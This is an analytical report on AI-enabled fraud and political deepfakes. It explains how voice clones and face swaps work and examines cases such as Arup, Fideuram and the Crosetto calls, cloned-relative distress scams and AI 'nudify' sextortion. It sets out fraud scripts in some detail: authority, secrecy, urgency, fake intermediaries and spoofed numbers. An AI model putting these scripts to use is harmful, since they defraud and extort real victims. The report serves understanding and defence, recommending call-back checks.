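# Targeted synthetic-media fraud and mass political deepfakes: what the record shows

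## The two threat models and what was predicted

Synthetic media are audio, images or video made or altered with generative AI. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not, and a voice clone is an AI imitation of a particular person's voice, made from a recording. The first deepfakes to draw wide attention, around 2017, put celebrities' faces into pornography. Since then, two other fears have driven much of the public debate. One is targeted fraud, in which an attacker deceives a chosen person or organisation to obtain money or access. The other is mass disinformation, in which someone spreads deliberate falsehoods to a large public to change beliefs or votes. Both may start from the same software, but fraud only has to deceive its target, while mass disinformation has to reach and persuade many people.

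### Making a voice or a face

Older speech synthesis rearranged a large stock of recorded fragments from one speaker into new sentences. A modern voice clone starts from a model already trained on many speakers. The attacker supplies a short recording of the target, and the software converts it into numbers that describe the voice (pitch, timbre, accent). It then uses those numbers to turn whatever the attacker types into speech that sounds like the target. A variant called voice conversion changes the attacker's own speech into the target's voice with little delay, which suits a live phone call. Some systems need as little as three seconds of audio, so a voicemail greeting can be enough, though a longer and cleaner sample usually gives a better copy.

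The classic face swap uses an autoencoder, a neural network in two halves. The encoder compresses a picture of a face into a short list of numbers that capture pose, expression and lighting, and the decoder rebuilds a face from the list. The maker trains one encoder on pictures of two people, A and B, with a separate decoder for each, then runs a video frame of A through the encoder and feeds the numbers to B's decoder. The decoder produces B's face with A's expression, and software blends it into the frame. Some makers add a second network that scores the fakes against real pictures and use the scores to train the autoencoder, a setup called a generative adversarial network.

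In 2018, making a deepfake took many pictures. *Deep Fakes* (2019), by the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, describes a New York Times reporter who fed a free program 1,861 images of himself and 1,023 of the actor Chris Pratt. He got a semi-realistic video, and needed an experienced helper to make a realistic one. The paper also cites a man who made what he called a "pretty good" video of a former schoolmate from about 380 photos on her social media accounts, so even then the victim did not have to be famous. Newer tools are trained in advance on many faces, and some can work from a single photograph, fast enough for a video call.

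A cheap fake is deceptive media made without AI, by cutting, slowing, miscaptioning or acting. Chesney and Citron open their article with an edited photograph of Emma González, a survivor of the 2018 Parkland school shooting, in which a torn copy of the US Constitution replaced a torn shooting target. Many people believed the forgery even though it was poor. Chesney and Citron say the damage stayed limited partly because the original was easy to find and journalists were already watching the story. Cheap fakes are this report's baseline for judging AI's marginal contribution, which is the harm that would not have happened if the attacker had lacked AI. That contribution is close to zero where an edited photograph would have been just as effective.

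### From fake to harm

A threat model states who attacks, whom, by what steps and for what gain. In targeted fraud, the attacker first picks someone who can move money or grant access, and learns enough about that person's work or family to sound plausible. AI can help at this stage, before any fake exists. *Artificial Intelligence Crime* (King et al., 2019), a review of the academic literature, describes social-media bots that send friend requests and harvest phone numbers, locations and relationship histories from people who accept. In past experiments such a bot succeeded with 30 to 40% of users. The attacker then invents a pretext, a reason for the contact and usually for haste, such as a confidential acquisition or a car accident, and uses a voice clone or face swap to assume an identity that makes it credible. Once the target pays, the attacker has to get the money beyond the reach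 of banks and police before anyone can recall the transfer.

All of these steps must work, but only once and on one person. An attacker who fails has wasted one phone call and can try the next person on the list. The fake has to convince someone under pressure, in private, for a few minutes.

Mass disinformation requires more steps to succeed than targeted fraud. Someone must make a fake and distribute it through platforms, broadcasters or automated calls. Enough recipients must believe it, and enough of those believers must switch their vote or stay at home to alter a result. Only a fraction of people are affected at each step, and these fractions multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fake reaches 200,000 voters, one in five believes it, and one believer in fifty switches sides. Those 800 voters would move the margin between two candidates by 1,600, which would change the result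 only in a very close race.

AI helps most in the early stages of a disinformation campaign, before the content reaches voters. The Munich Security Conference (2024), in an analysis of that year's elections, divided disinformation campaigns into actors, behaviour and content. AI lowers the skill that actors need, makes networks of automated accounts cheaper and less conspicuous, and makes the content more realistic. None of this guarantees an audience open to persuasion. According to the same analysis, most disinformation reaches a small fraction of voters, most of whom are already highly partisan.

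A mass fake must also circulate widely to work, so the person it depicts will probably hear of it and can answer. Attackers can get round this with timing. Chesney and Citron write of "decisional chokepoints", short windows in which people make choices they cannot take back. A fake that appears just before the polls open leaves little time for a rebuttal. (A fraudster creates such a window at will, by insisting that the payment go out today.)

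Deepfakes can do political harm without changing an election result. Chesney and Citron expected fakes to cast doubt on the legitimacy of more elections than they would tip. They also coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. They argued that this dividend grows as the public learns about deepfakes, so it could become a serious problem even if no fake ever changed a vote.

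### Audience and aim

By January 2025 some commentators had concluded that the targeted-fraud model was the more accurate one. *Deepfakes proved a different threat than expected*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece, argued that the feared election disruption had not occurred and that the real harms were harassment and social engineering, the manipulation of people into handing over money or access. This contrast combines two separate questions: how many people receive the fake, and whether the attacker wants money or a political effect. Jon Bateman's *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media in the Financial System* (2020) had already distinguished "narrowcast" fakes, which go privately to a few chosen targets, from "broadcast" ones, and applied both terms to financial crime.

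Crossing audience with aim gives four combinations, and all of them occur.

- **Few recipients, money.** An employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video meeting with fake colleagues.
- **Many recipients, money.** Graphika's *Deepfakes Seek Deep Pockets* describes almost 30 TikTok accounts that used deepfakes of the musician Jaden Smith to offer financial giveaways. The company, which analyses online networks, found more than 50 cases of AI-boosted scam content across three platforms in a single month.
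- **Many recipients, politics.** Up to 25,000 New Hampshire voters received a call in January 2024 in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote.
- **Few recipients, politics.** Harassers use fabricated sexual images to push women out of public life, a practice the Munich Security Conference describes as increasing. Such a threat can work on the woman who receives it even if nobody else ever sees the images. Once the harasser publishes them, the case becomes one of many recipients.

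Arup and the New Hampshire call differ in both audience and aim, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters. The giveaway scams are a more informative comparison because they, like political fakes, reach large audiences. A scammer who reaches a million people may profit if only ten pay, while a propagandist has to persuade far more than ten. If broadcast scams succeed where broadcast propaganda fails, the obstacle is the number of people who have to be persuaded, not wide distribution.

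A fake that shows a politician isn't necessarily political either. Palacký University Olomouc, in the Czech Republic, describes investment scams that used deepfakes of President Petr Pavel and the politician Andrej Babiš to promise miraculous gains. In the same article, the university notes that deepfake videos had so far been used mainly for scams, then predicts that AI will soon deceive voters "on a massive scale". Many other forecasters also went from describing scams to predicting mass political deception.

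### The forecasts of 2018 to early 2024

In February 2018, Brundage, Avin, Clark and colleagues set out scenarios for both fraud and political propaganda in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The fraud scenarios included messages in the writing style of a victim's real contacts, and chatbots that might eventually "masquerade visually as another person in a video chat". The political ones included realistic videos of state leaders making inflammatory comments, and personalised messages to voters in swing districts. Brundage and colleagues did not offer these as definitive forecasts, and they knew of no publicly documented AI-based attack at the time.

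Brundage and colleagues' reasoning has held up better than most of their individual scenarios. Attackers had always faced a trade-off. A generic phishing email, which tricks people into giving up passwords or money, costs almost nothing to send but rarely works. A message tailored to one victim works more often but takes skilled labour. Automating the research and writing weakens this trade-off, so they expected attacks to become more effective, more finely targeted and more frequent at the same time. They added that an attacker might no longer need to speak the victim's language. UNICRI, the UN's crime research institute, reported in *Cybercrime in the age of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) that cybercriminals no longer need language, design or programming skills. That supports the mechanism but doesn't measure the damage. The same logic applies to voters in swing districts, and it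 blurs the line between targeting a few people and reaching many, because a campaign could send a million people a different fake each.

Chesney and Citron, who circulated their article in 2018 and published it in 2019, also covered both threats. They predicted blackmail with fabricated material, including sextortion (a threat to publish sexual images, real or fabricated, unless the victim pays or complies), and false kidnapping claims backed by fake audio or video of the supposed hostage. They were much bolder about elections, writing that if executed and timed well enough, "such interventions are bound to tip an outcome ...". The Carnegie Endowment (2019), an American foreign-policy institute, reported that experts were already warning of a threat to national security, democracy and "the world order".

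The nearest thing to a systematic ranking came out of University College London, where 31 people from universities, business, police and government met for two days in February 2019. They assessed 18 kinds of AI-enabled crime on four scales: harm, criminal profit, achievability and difficulty of defeat. The organisers scored each crime as

min(achievability + difficulty of defeat, harm + profit),

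so a crime had to be both feasible and damaging to rank high. Audio and video impersonation came top. The delegates had in mind a fake child asking elderly parents for money on a video call as well as a fake public figure saying something reprehensible. Tailored phishing and AI-written fake news also made the top six.

When the organisers published the results in 2020, they noted that impersonation had scored lower on profit than on the other scales, because impersonators seeking money would probably find individuals easier to fool than institutions. The Arup loss alone casts doubt on that assumption. The organisers also conceded that current worries about electoral interference had influenced the rankings, and that delegates tended to rank severe harm to single victims below lesser or vaguer harm to society. A method that favours widespread harm will tend to rank mass disinformation above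 fraud, whatever the evidence for either.

Bateman wrote in August 2020 that many groups were already working against political deepfakes but had yet to focus on the distinctive threat to the financial system. Bateman judged that threat low for the time being. The first documented cases of deepfake fraud and extortion had only just appeared, and industry experts disagreed widely about whether the threat would grow.

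By early 2024, with a record number of elections ahead, the most prominent warnings were about politics. In January the World Economic Forum (2024) called manipulated and falsified information "the most severe short-term risk the world faces", linking the danger to generative AI and to elections in which almost three billion people were due to vote. According to IISD, a sustainable-development institute, the ranking came from a survey of 1,490 experts and applied to the following two years; over ten years, environmental risks dominated. The ranking reflected experts' fears about all kinds of false information, so it is weak evidence about deepfakes in particular.

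Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the European Commission, likened AI-enabled disinformation to an "atomic bomb", the Financial Times reported in February 2024. She also warned that a deepfake takes just 30 minutes to make and that extensive use could undermine fair elections, according to Digital Watch's *EU concerned about deepfakes in elections*. The 30-minute figure covers only production and doesn't measure whether people believe a deepfake, act on it or change an election's outcome as a result.

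### What would count as evidence

If the fraud model is right, investigators should find payments, with sums and dates, that victims made because of a fake. A call-back check, in which the target confirms a request through a channel already known to belong to the supposed sender, should stop attacks even when the fake is excellent. Losses should also exceed what the same criminals could have stolen without AI. This is the hardest claim to establish, because business email compromise, in which someone posing as a manager or supplier gets an employee to send money, was thriving long before voice clones. A World Economic Forum article from January 2025 called social engineering a real danger of deepfakes, but reported that Kudelski Security's incident-response team had never met an advanced deepfake in the many cases it handles each year, and that basic deception still dominated.

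The disinformation model predicts something observable at each step. A fake should reach many persuadable voters, surveys or experiments should find that people believe it, and turnout or votes should shift among those exposed compared with similar people who were not. To change the outcome, the shift must exceed the winning margin. An AI fake should also achieve more than a simple fake made without AI would have, which an audit of 78 election deepfakes later tested. Some forecasts are easier to check than others. The World Economic Forum's two-year horizon ran out in January 2026, but "sooner or later" has no deadline, so an election that passes without incident cannot refute it.

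Evidence of harm is easier to get for fraud than for political deepfakes. A bank transfer leaves a record, but ballots are secret, so a political fake could change votes without anyone being able to prove it. Political deepfakes are more likely to be reported, however, because they circulate in the open and reporters and researchers look for them, while a company that has paid an impostor has good reason to keep quiet.

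## Fake executives and ministers: Arup, Fideuram and the calls that failed

The public learned late about the frauds at Arup and Fideuram. Arup reported its loss to the Hong Kong police in January 2024. The police described the case to reporters in February without naming the firm, and the Financial Times identified it in May. Fideuram, the private-banking arm of the Italian group Intesa Sanpaolo, paid out the money in February 2026, and the newspaper Corriere della Sera broke the story seven months later.

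Both were executive impersonation, the form of business email compromise in which the fraudster poses as someone senior. By the FBI's count, business email compromise of all kinds costs American victims billions of dollars a year. It predates voice clones, so a fraud that used a clone may not have needed it.

### Arup, January 2024

In mid-January an employee in the finance department of Arup's Hong Kong office received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in Britain, according to Kong's *‘Everyone looked real’* in the South China Morning Post. The employee was suspicious until he joined a group video meeting and saw the finance chief alongside other people who, in a police account relayed by Dezeen's *Arup victim of multimillion-dollar deepfake video scam in Hong Kong*, "looked and sounded just like colleagues he recognized".

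The fake finance chief spent most of the meeting giving instructions and ended it in a hurry, according to The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million*, which covered the police briefing. The fraudsters then carried on by instant message. Within a week the employee had sent HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) to five Hong Kong bank accounts in 15 transfers. He discovered the fraud when he checked with head office in Britain, as Prakash reported in *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm* (2024). All the money had gone by the time the police received a report on 29 January, according to Hong Kong Free Press. Arup confirmed that the fraudsters used fake voices and images, and said none of its internal systems had been compromised.

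Accounts differ on how many of the people in the meeting were fake. Holmes, a lawyer who reviewed the case for the firm Stewarts, mentions several participants but only one deepfake, the finance chief. Baron Chan, the police superintendent who briefed reporters, said that "everyone you see is fake". Chan had access to the investigation, so his version deserves more weight. The Standard reports that four to six staff were in the meeting and that the fraudsters told other Arup employees to attend. The fraudsters also approached Hong Kong staff by WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video calls, so they may have been looking for more than one person who could pay.

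The police say the meeting was a recording, though many retellings suggest a live conversation. The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to a legislator in June 2024, said the employee and the fraudster did not interact at all. China Daily (2024) reported only that the fakes avoided extended conversation, which allows for a brief exchange. Police believed that the fraudsters had downloaded public video clips and recordings of the finance chief's voice and used them to build the meeting. No court has tested this account, and police had made no arrests by May 2024.

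The finance chief on the call was a recording, so the employee could have exposed the fraud by asking almost any question. But the long instructions and hasty exit gave the employee little chance, so the fraudsters didn't need software that could hold a conversation. Tyler Chan, a senior inspector in the police cybercrime bureau, explained that fraudsters pose as supervisors because subordinates generally don't interrupt them.

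A fraudster used much the same method in Hong Kong that May, three months after police publicised the first case. An employee of a multinational trading company received a WhatsApp message from a supposed finance chief in Britain, attended a video meeting of nearly 30 minutes and sent almost HK$4 million to a local account. Police believe the fraudster had altered public videos and played them during the meeting.

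Of all the cases here, Arup offers the clearest evidence of what AI added to the fraud, because the employee was suspicious when he had only the message and paid after seeing the video. But the evidence that the video changed his mind seems to be his own account, and after sending HK$200 million to criminals, he had reason to stress how convincing they were. It is also impossible to know whether a phone call from a competent actor would have reassured him just as well.

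### Fideuram, February 2026

The Fideuram fraud began with a WhatsApp text message to Paolo Molesini, then the bank's chairman. It appeared to come from Carlo Messina, Intesa's chief executive, and asked for urgent help with an overseas transaction, according to Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026). Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) explains why the request was plausible. Intesa owns Fideuram, and the message mentioned technical problems that kept Intesa from acting directly. The sum, close to €100 million, was normal for such a deal and well within the means of a bank that manages €450 billion.

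Molesini then received a call from someone who sounded like Paolo Nastasi, managing partner of the law firm A&O Shearman in Italy, whom Molesini knew personally. The caller offered to act as intermediary. The real Nastasi knew nothing about it, according to il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026); the fraudsters had cloned his voice. Emails that seemed to come from his firm followed, with details of the companies and accounts to pay. There were 11 forged documents, according to *Des escrocs ont utilisé un deepfake vocal généré par IA*, on the French site Developpez.com. Molesini told the finance director to go ahead, and about €95 million left the bank, mainly for China and Hong Kong, without the fraudsters needing to break into any computer system.

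One version differs on who made the phone call. *Una telefonata dall'ad di Intesa* (Zazoom Social News, 2026), which carries an extract from the newspaper Il Fatto Quotidiano, begins with a cloned voice on a WhatsApp call, and its headline identifies the caller as Intesa's chief executive. Il Post and il Giornale, both retelling Corriere della Sera, report that the false Messina sent a written message and the false lawyer then called. Reuters, which had two sources of its own, gives the same sequence, so this version is more likely. If it is right, the fraudsters did not need to imitate the chief executive's voice.

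The timing is uncertain too. Forbes Italia's *Fideuram, 95 milioni trasferiti dopo un falso messaggio del ceo Messina* (2026) says the transfers went out within a few hours, while an extract from La Stampa in Libero 24x7's *Banche, truffa con l'Ai* dates the fraud to 23–25 February. Fideuram's internal controls raised the alarm soon enough to save much of the money. A Chinese bank blocked and returned more than €40 million, and prosecutors in Milan, working with magistrates in Lisbon, traced another €13 million to a Portuguese bank.

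The published totals don't add up. Reuters' sources gave about €53 million recovered and €36 million missing, which leaves €6 million of the €95 million total unexplained. il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l’IA truffate tre banche* (2026) gives €59 million recovered, which may simply be €95 million minus the missing €36 million. Zazoom Social News' *Indagato un israeliano per la truffa all’ex presidente di banca Fideuram* (2026), relaying the news site Open, gives €39.5 million still missing. That would mean €55.5 million recovered, which fits best with "more than" €40 million from China and "more than" €13 million from Portugal. The reporting only narrows the net loss to between €36 million and €40 million, which is more than the whole Arup loss.

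Some of the missing money went through accounts in Malta, then Luxembourg and the Netherlands, then a Canadian money-transfer platform, and ended up in two Bitcoin wallets, according to *Truffa Fideuram indagato un 48enne israeliano* (Zazoom Social News, 2026), which carries an extract from Corriere. Prosecutors link the wallets, and about €4 million, to a 48-year-old Israeli man, though they aren't sure his identity is real. They are investigating him for aggravated fraud and impersonation. Molesini, who resigned in March citing personal reasons, is not under investigation.

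Il Giornale reported that Milan prosecutors are also investigating frauds involving cloned voices at two other Italian banks, one where a manager authorised about €24 million in May 2026 and a smaller one where the fraud was about €2 million. Libero 24x7's headline names Banca Ifis and a cooperative bank as the other victims. Prosecutors had not linked the three cases as of late September.

The clone's effect is harder to isolate at Fideuram than at Arup, because no account mentions Molesini doubting the WhatsApp message before the phone call. The clone gave him what looked like independent confirmation from someone he knew. But the supposed lawyer rang him, so he never checked by calling Messina or Nastasi on a number he already had. The finance director's involvement in the payment added little protection if the director simply relied on Molesini's word, because only Molesini would then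 have judged whether the request was genuine.

### An energy firm, a defence minister and a secretary of state

The case that made this kind of fraud famous is among the least certain. In March 2019 the head of a British energy company took a call from a man he believed to be the chief executive of its German parent. The caller asked him to send €220,000 to a Hungarian supplier within the hour, and he did. The fraudsters rang again to say that the parent had reimbursed him, then a third time to ask for more money. By then he had noticed that no reimbursement had arrived and that the call came from an Austrian number, so he refused. The company's insurer, Euler Hermes, described the case to the Wall Street Journal that August. The victim had recognised his boss's slight German accent and the melody of his speech, and the insurer's fraud expert concluded that the caller had used voice-generating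 software. Nobody has published a recording or a technical analysis, so the caller could have been a talented mimic.

The evidence is somewhat better in the Italian case of February 2025. Fraudsters telephoned some of the country's richest business owners in the name of Guido Crosetto, the defence minister, and asked for money to free journalists they falsely said had been kidnapped in the Middle East. Massimo Moratti, an oil businessman and former president of the football club Inter Milan, made two transfers of just over €470,000 each to a Dutch account, according to L'Unione Sarda's *Fraud in the name of Minister Crosetto*. ANSA's *Crosetto fraud suspect has grave criminal record history* (2025) cites investigative sources as saying that the fraudsters asked him for another million. LaPresse's *Milan Crosetto scam Moratti's money found in Dutch account* (2025) reports that prosecutors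 had frozen the money by 12 February, about a week after he paid. He later got nearly all of it back.

The scam relied on more than a cloned voice. Targets spoke to people posing as the minister, a general or members of the minister's staff, according to Espansione TV's *Truffa del falso Crosetto sentiti imprenditori e staff* (2025). A report in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, adds that the calls seemed to come from the real telephone numbers of ministry staff. The false Crosetto said that he could not use the ministry's money, but that the Bank of Italy would repay whatever the target sent. According to another report in the database, investigators stressed that the victims mistakenly believed they had to obey an order from the authorities. A defence ministry official said that the fraudsters had "reproduced" the minister's voice, but ANSA's *Moratti,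 Menarini, Beretta victims of Crosetto scam* (2025) describes the use of an AI voice as alleged.

The fraudsters contacted Giorgio Armani, the head of Prada and the families behind Beretta and the Esselunga supermarkets, among others, but only Moratti is known to have paid. Publicity was a bigger problem for them than refusals. Crosetto went public on X once he learned that someone was using his name, and people who had read about the scam were less likely to believe a story about kidnapped journalists.

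Impostors don't always seek money. In June 2025 someone opened an account on the messaging app Signal with a display name resembling a State Department email address for Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state. The impostor contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress, and left at least two of them voicemails in an AI imitation of Rubio's voice. According to a State Department cable reported by the Washington Post that July, the impostor probably wanted access to information or accounts. A US official told the Associated Press that the attempts were unsuccessful and not very sophisticated.

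Voice clones work well in voicemail because nobody can interrupt them. A successful attempt of this kind would also have been harder to discover than Moratti's payment, because a bank can trace a transfer, while a foreign minister who shares information with an impostor on Signal may never find out.

### What stopped the attempts on Ferrari and WPP

In July 2024 a Ferrari executive received WhatsApp messages from an unfamiliar number in the name of Benedetto Vigna, the company's chief executive. They mentioned a big acquisition, asked the executive to be ready to sign a confidentiality agreement and urged discretion. A phone call followed in a good imitation of Vigna's southern Italian accent. The caller wanted help with a deal involving China. *Italian elite targeted by scammers using AI voice impersonation* (2025), a Bloomberg story in The Star, reports that the caller asked the executive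 to prepare a large sum for transfer.

The executive noticed something slightly mechanical in the voice, so he asked the caller for the title of a book that Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier. The call then ended, as Bloomberg first reported that month. The question would have worked even if the voice clone had been flawless, although a fraudster who had been reading Vigna's messages might have known the title.

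The attempt on WPP, the British advertising group, looked more like the Arup case. The fraudsters opened a WhatsApp account with a public photograph of the chief executive, Mark Read, and used it to set up a Microsoft Teams meeting with the head of one of the group's agencies. In the meeting they used a voice clone and YouTube footage of another senior executive, and impersonated Read off camera through the chat window. They asked the agency head to set up a new business, in an attempt to get money and personal details. The Guardian reported the attempt in May 2024 from an email in which Read credited the vigilance of staff, including the executive who was approached. Read did not say which detail gave the fraud away, so the WPP case is weaker evidence than the Ferrari case for any particular defence. He did tell colleagues to be wary of secret acquisitions or payments that nobody else knew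 about, a warning that works whether or not the voice is real.

Neither Ferrari nor Arup reported that software had caught the fake. Listening is not a reliable alternative, because people in experiments often mistake a cloned voice for the real speaker. The Ferrari executive did not have to rely on his ear, and Arup's employee did not have to judge the video. A call to head office exposed the Arup fraud when the employee finally made it, and would have done so on the first day.

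These cases are not a representative sample, because companies can be proud to report catching an impostor but may not disclose a small loss. Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, told Dezeen that the firm faced regular attacks, including fake invoices, WhatsApp voice spoofing and deepfakes. The ratio of failed to successful attempts of this kind is unknown.

### How much depended on AI

Two older frauds serve as a baseline because they followed nearly the same scripts without voice clones. In its first article on Fideuram, il Giornale mentions a loss of about 18 million at Maire Tecnimont, an Italian engineering group. The Economic Times, an Indian newspaper, had reported the details in January 2019. Fraudsters emailed the head of the group's Indian subsidiary in the name of its chief executive, then held a series of conference calls about a confidential acquisition in China. Several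 people on the calls played roles, including those of the chief executive and a Swiss lawyer. They said the group could not pay from Italy because of regulatory problems, and the subsidiary sent $18.6 million to Hong Kong within a week. The Fideuram fraud added a voice clone but was otherwise similar, with an overseas deal, a parent company that supposedly could not make the payment itself, and a lawyer who vouched for the deal.

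The Moratti fraud has a French predecessor. From 2015 a gang posed as Jean-Yves Le Drian, then France's defence minister, and asked wealthy people and officials for secret help paying ransoms for hostages. On some video calls a man wore a silicone mask of the minister's face, which is a cheap fake in the strict sense. The gang took more than €50 million, over fifty times what the false Crosetto got from Moratti. A Paris court convicted the gang's leader, Gilbert Chikli, in 2020.

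So neither the pretexts nor losses of this size required AI, but AI changes who can attempt the fraud and against whom. The Tecnimont fraudsters needed a cast who could improvise on a conference call, and the French gang needed an actor and a mask. At Arup, the fraudsters could replace the whole cast with a recording built from public clips. This fits Brundage and colleagues' 2018 forecast that automation would make tailored deception cheaper.

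AI also makes it less risky to impersonate someone whom the target knows well. An actor can pass as a minister to a businessman who has only heard the minister on television, but it is much harder to pass as Nastasi to a man who knows him personally, or to impersonate several of an employee's colleagues in a meeting. Judging by the published facts, cloning probably helped substantially at Arup and Fideuram. It probably helped little in the Moratti fraud, where a good impressionist might have done as well, and it may not have helped at all at the energy firm.

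The deceptions also needed authority, secrecy and urgency, all ordinary tools of fraud. Authority gave the target a reason to comply and made questions seem disrespectful. Secrecy did more damage because it cut the target off from colleagues who could have exposed the lie. The callers invoked a "confidential" deal at Arup, a promised confidentiality agreement at Ferrari and a hostage rescue for Moratti. Urgency varied. The energy executive had an hour, while Arup's employee took up to a week to make his 15 transfers. He had ample time to call London, so the haste at Arup served mainly to end the meeting before he could ask anything.

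Weak payment rules allowed people who believed the fraudsters to transfer money. Holmes suggests that two-step verification of payment instructions might have prevented the Arup fraud, but that depends on the second step. A second signature adds little if the second person relies on the first, and a second message adds nothing if the fraudsters send it, as the false lawyer's call to Molesini shows. A useful rule would require a call-back check before any payment to a new account, however senior the person asking. Such a rule would also have stopped the Tecnimont callers, who had no AI.

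## Extortion and distress calls: cloned relatives and fabricated sexual images

In a distress scam, someone poses as a relative in trouble who needs money at once. The scam exploits the trust of families, who usually accept a familiar voice as proof. A company can require a second check before it pays anyone, but most families have no such rule. Ferraro (2026), in testimony to a US Senate committee, gave the example of a daughter who calls from college for a few hundred dollars and gets the money without question.

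### Calls from a supposed daughter

On 9 July 2025 Sharon Brightwell of Dover, Florida, answered a call that appeared to come from her daughter's number. She heard a young woman sobbing about a car accident, according to WFLA's *Hillsborough woman conned out of $15K after AI clones daughter's voice* (2025), the local television report that broke the story. The Nightly's *Sharon Brightwell* adds that the caller claimed to have hit a pregnant woman while texting at the wheel, and said the police had taken her phone. A man posing as the daughter's lawyer then asked for bail money and warned Brightwell not to tell the bank what it was for. She withdrew $15,000 and handed it to a "legal courier" who came to her house. Soon afterwards she reached her real daughter and realised she had been defrauded.

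The evidence for a clone is that Brightwell recognised her daughter's voice. "There is nobody that could convince me that it wasn't her," she told WFLA. FOX 13's *Dover woman loses $15K after scammers used artificial intelligence to impersonate daughter* attributes the cloning theory to Brightwell, who thinks the fraudsters may have taken audio from social media videos. The AI Incident Database calls the voice "purportedly" cloned. The Independent's headline, *Woman conned out of $15K after AI clones daughter's voice*, states the cloning as fact, but the article drew on the same WFLA interview. Nobody has published a recording of the call.

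The rest of the fraud needed no AI. Cheap calling software can display a false caller number, and the story had been used before. Bitdefender's *Florida Woman Loses $15K to AI Voice Scam Mimicking Daughter in Distress*, a security company's blog post, describes a call to a family in the San Francisco Bay Area a year earlier. That call involved a son instead of a daughter, but the crash, the injured pregnant woman, the $15,000 and the courier were the same.

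According to Gizmodo's account of her Senate testimony, Jennifer DeStefano of Scottsdale, Arizona, received a kidnapping call on 20 January 2023. She answered an unknown number and heard what she took to be her 15-year-old daughter, Brianna, crying. Courthouse News reported that Brianna was out of town for a ski race. A man said he had kidnapped the girl and demanded $1 million, then lowered the ransom to $50,000, according to Inside Edition's *Mom Testifies AI Kidnapping Scam Used Her Daughter's Voice* (2023). DeStefano found out after about five minutes that Brianna was safe with her father, and paid nothing.

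DeStefano was as sure as Brightwell. In testimony quoted in Democracy Now!'s *Arizona Mother Recounts Horror of Deepfake Kidnapping Scam* (2023), she said she recognised her daughter's sobs and "the way she spoke", which is harder to attribute to a stranger crying. But she was recalling a few terrifying minutes almost five months later. The Daily Wire's *Mom Tells Senate Terrifying Story Of Ransom Plot Using AI* notes that Brianna had no public social media accounts but had given interviews about school and sports. The caller could therefore have found a sample of her voice, but would also have had to connect Brianna to her mother's phone number. Alternatively, a gang may have dialled many numbers and happened to reach a mother whose daughter was away.

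A police investigation might have settled the question. But according to *Scottsdale mom testifies about 'terrorizing' AI scam*, an Arizona television report, DeStefano said the police treated the call as a prank because nobody had paid any money or been kidnapped.

### What the calls were like before cloning

Fake distress calls worked long before voice cloning. In the grandparent scam, the caller said something like "Grandma, it's me" and waited for the listener to supply a name. Tears or a bad line explained why the voice sounded odd, and an accomplice posing as a lawyer or police officer soon took over. In a virtual kidnapping, one person screamed or wept in the background while another made threats and kept the parent on the phone so that the parent could not call the child. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Summer Scams Series* cites a US Federal Trade Commission warning that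 fraudsters use AI to enhance the grandparent scam.

The callers in both cases followed the older pattern. The supposed daughter cried and said a few sentences, then a man made the demand. Fraudsters using a clone would have needed only a short clip, which they could have prepared in advance, as the Arup fraudsters did with their video. An actress might have managed it too. Crying distorts anyone's voice, and a frightened parent expects it to sound wrong, so a parent could be certain of the voice whether it was cloned or acted. Cloning is plausible but unproven in both cases.

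A call to the daughter would have exposed either fraud, and this is how DeStefano escaped. Brightwell's callers had prepared for this by claiming that the police had taken her daughter's phone, so that calling it would seem pointless.

Fraudsters can also fake the evidence that a suspicious relative asks for. *Criminals Using Altered Proof-of-Life Media to Extort Victims in Virtual Kidnapping*, an FBI warning from December 2025, describes criminals who alter photographs from social media and send them as proof that they are holding someone. They usually make contact by text message, demand a ransom and threaten violence if the family does not pay immediately. Some use timed messages, which disappear before anyone can check the images closely for mistakes, so the FBI advises families to take screenshots.

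The FBI's warning is weak evidence of AI use, because criminals can alter a photograph with ordinary editing software. CyberMaterial (2025) pointed out that the FBI gave no figures for how common the practice is. The photographs only appear to be independent confirmation, like the false lawyer's call in the Fideuram fraud.

### How a false image becomes a threat

Sextortion used to depend on a real picture. In the most common financial form, an offender uses a fake social media account to persuade a teenage boy to send a nude image, then immediately demands money. This pattern appears in the *2025 CyberTipline Report* from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of child sexual exploitation in the United States.

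AI lets offenders obtain a sexual image without persuading the victim to send one. The offender copies an ordinary photograph from a public profile and runs it through a "nudify" app, which generates a naked body to match the person's face and pose. The offender then sends the result to the victim and threatens to share it with friends, family or school. Offenders often write the threat across the image, along with serious criminal accusations and sometimes the child's personal details, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Nine reports a week from UK children facing online 'sextortion'* (2026). The foundation is a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse images online.

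Some offenders want money or gift cards, and others want more images. A victim who sends a real image to stop the release of a fake one gives the offender much stronger material for the next demand.

Victims know that the image is false, but the threat works because they fear what other people will believe. To deny the image in advance, they would have to tell parents or classmates that it exists, which is what they want to avoid. Even people who know that it is fake may look at it, share it and joke about it. *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) quotes a child-safety official who told the Internet Watch Foundation that children who call Childline, a British counselling service, about such images are often "frightened, ashamed, and unsure where to turn".

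Elijah Heacock, a 16-year-old from Glasgow, Kentucky, received such a threat in February 2025. The offender sent him a nude image of Elijah and demanded $3,000 to keep it from his friends and family, according to CBS News' *A teen died after being blackmailed with A.I.-generated nudes*. WPLN, a Tennessee public radio station, reported that he sent $50 and the offender replied that it was not enough. His family told LEX 18, a Kentucky television station, that he received 150 messages in 20 minutes. Elijah died by suicide on 28 February. His parents learned of the extortion when they found the messages on his phone.

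Because of those messages, the threat and the demand are better documented than anything said in the Brightwell or DeStefano calls. The claim that the offender made the images with AI comes from the family. His father made it on Good Morning America, where he said the offender had also threatened to harm them. Officials began investigating whether the death was connected to financial sextortion.

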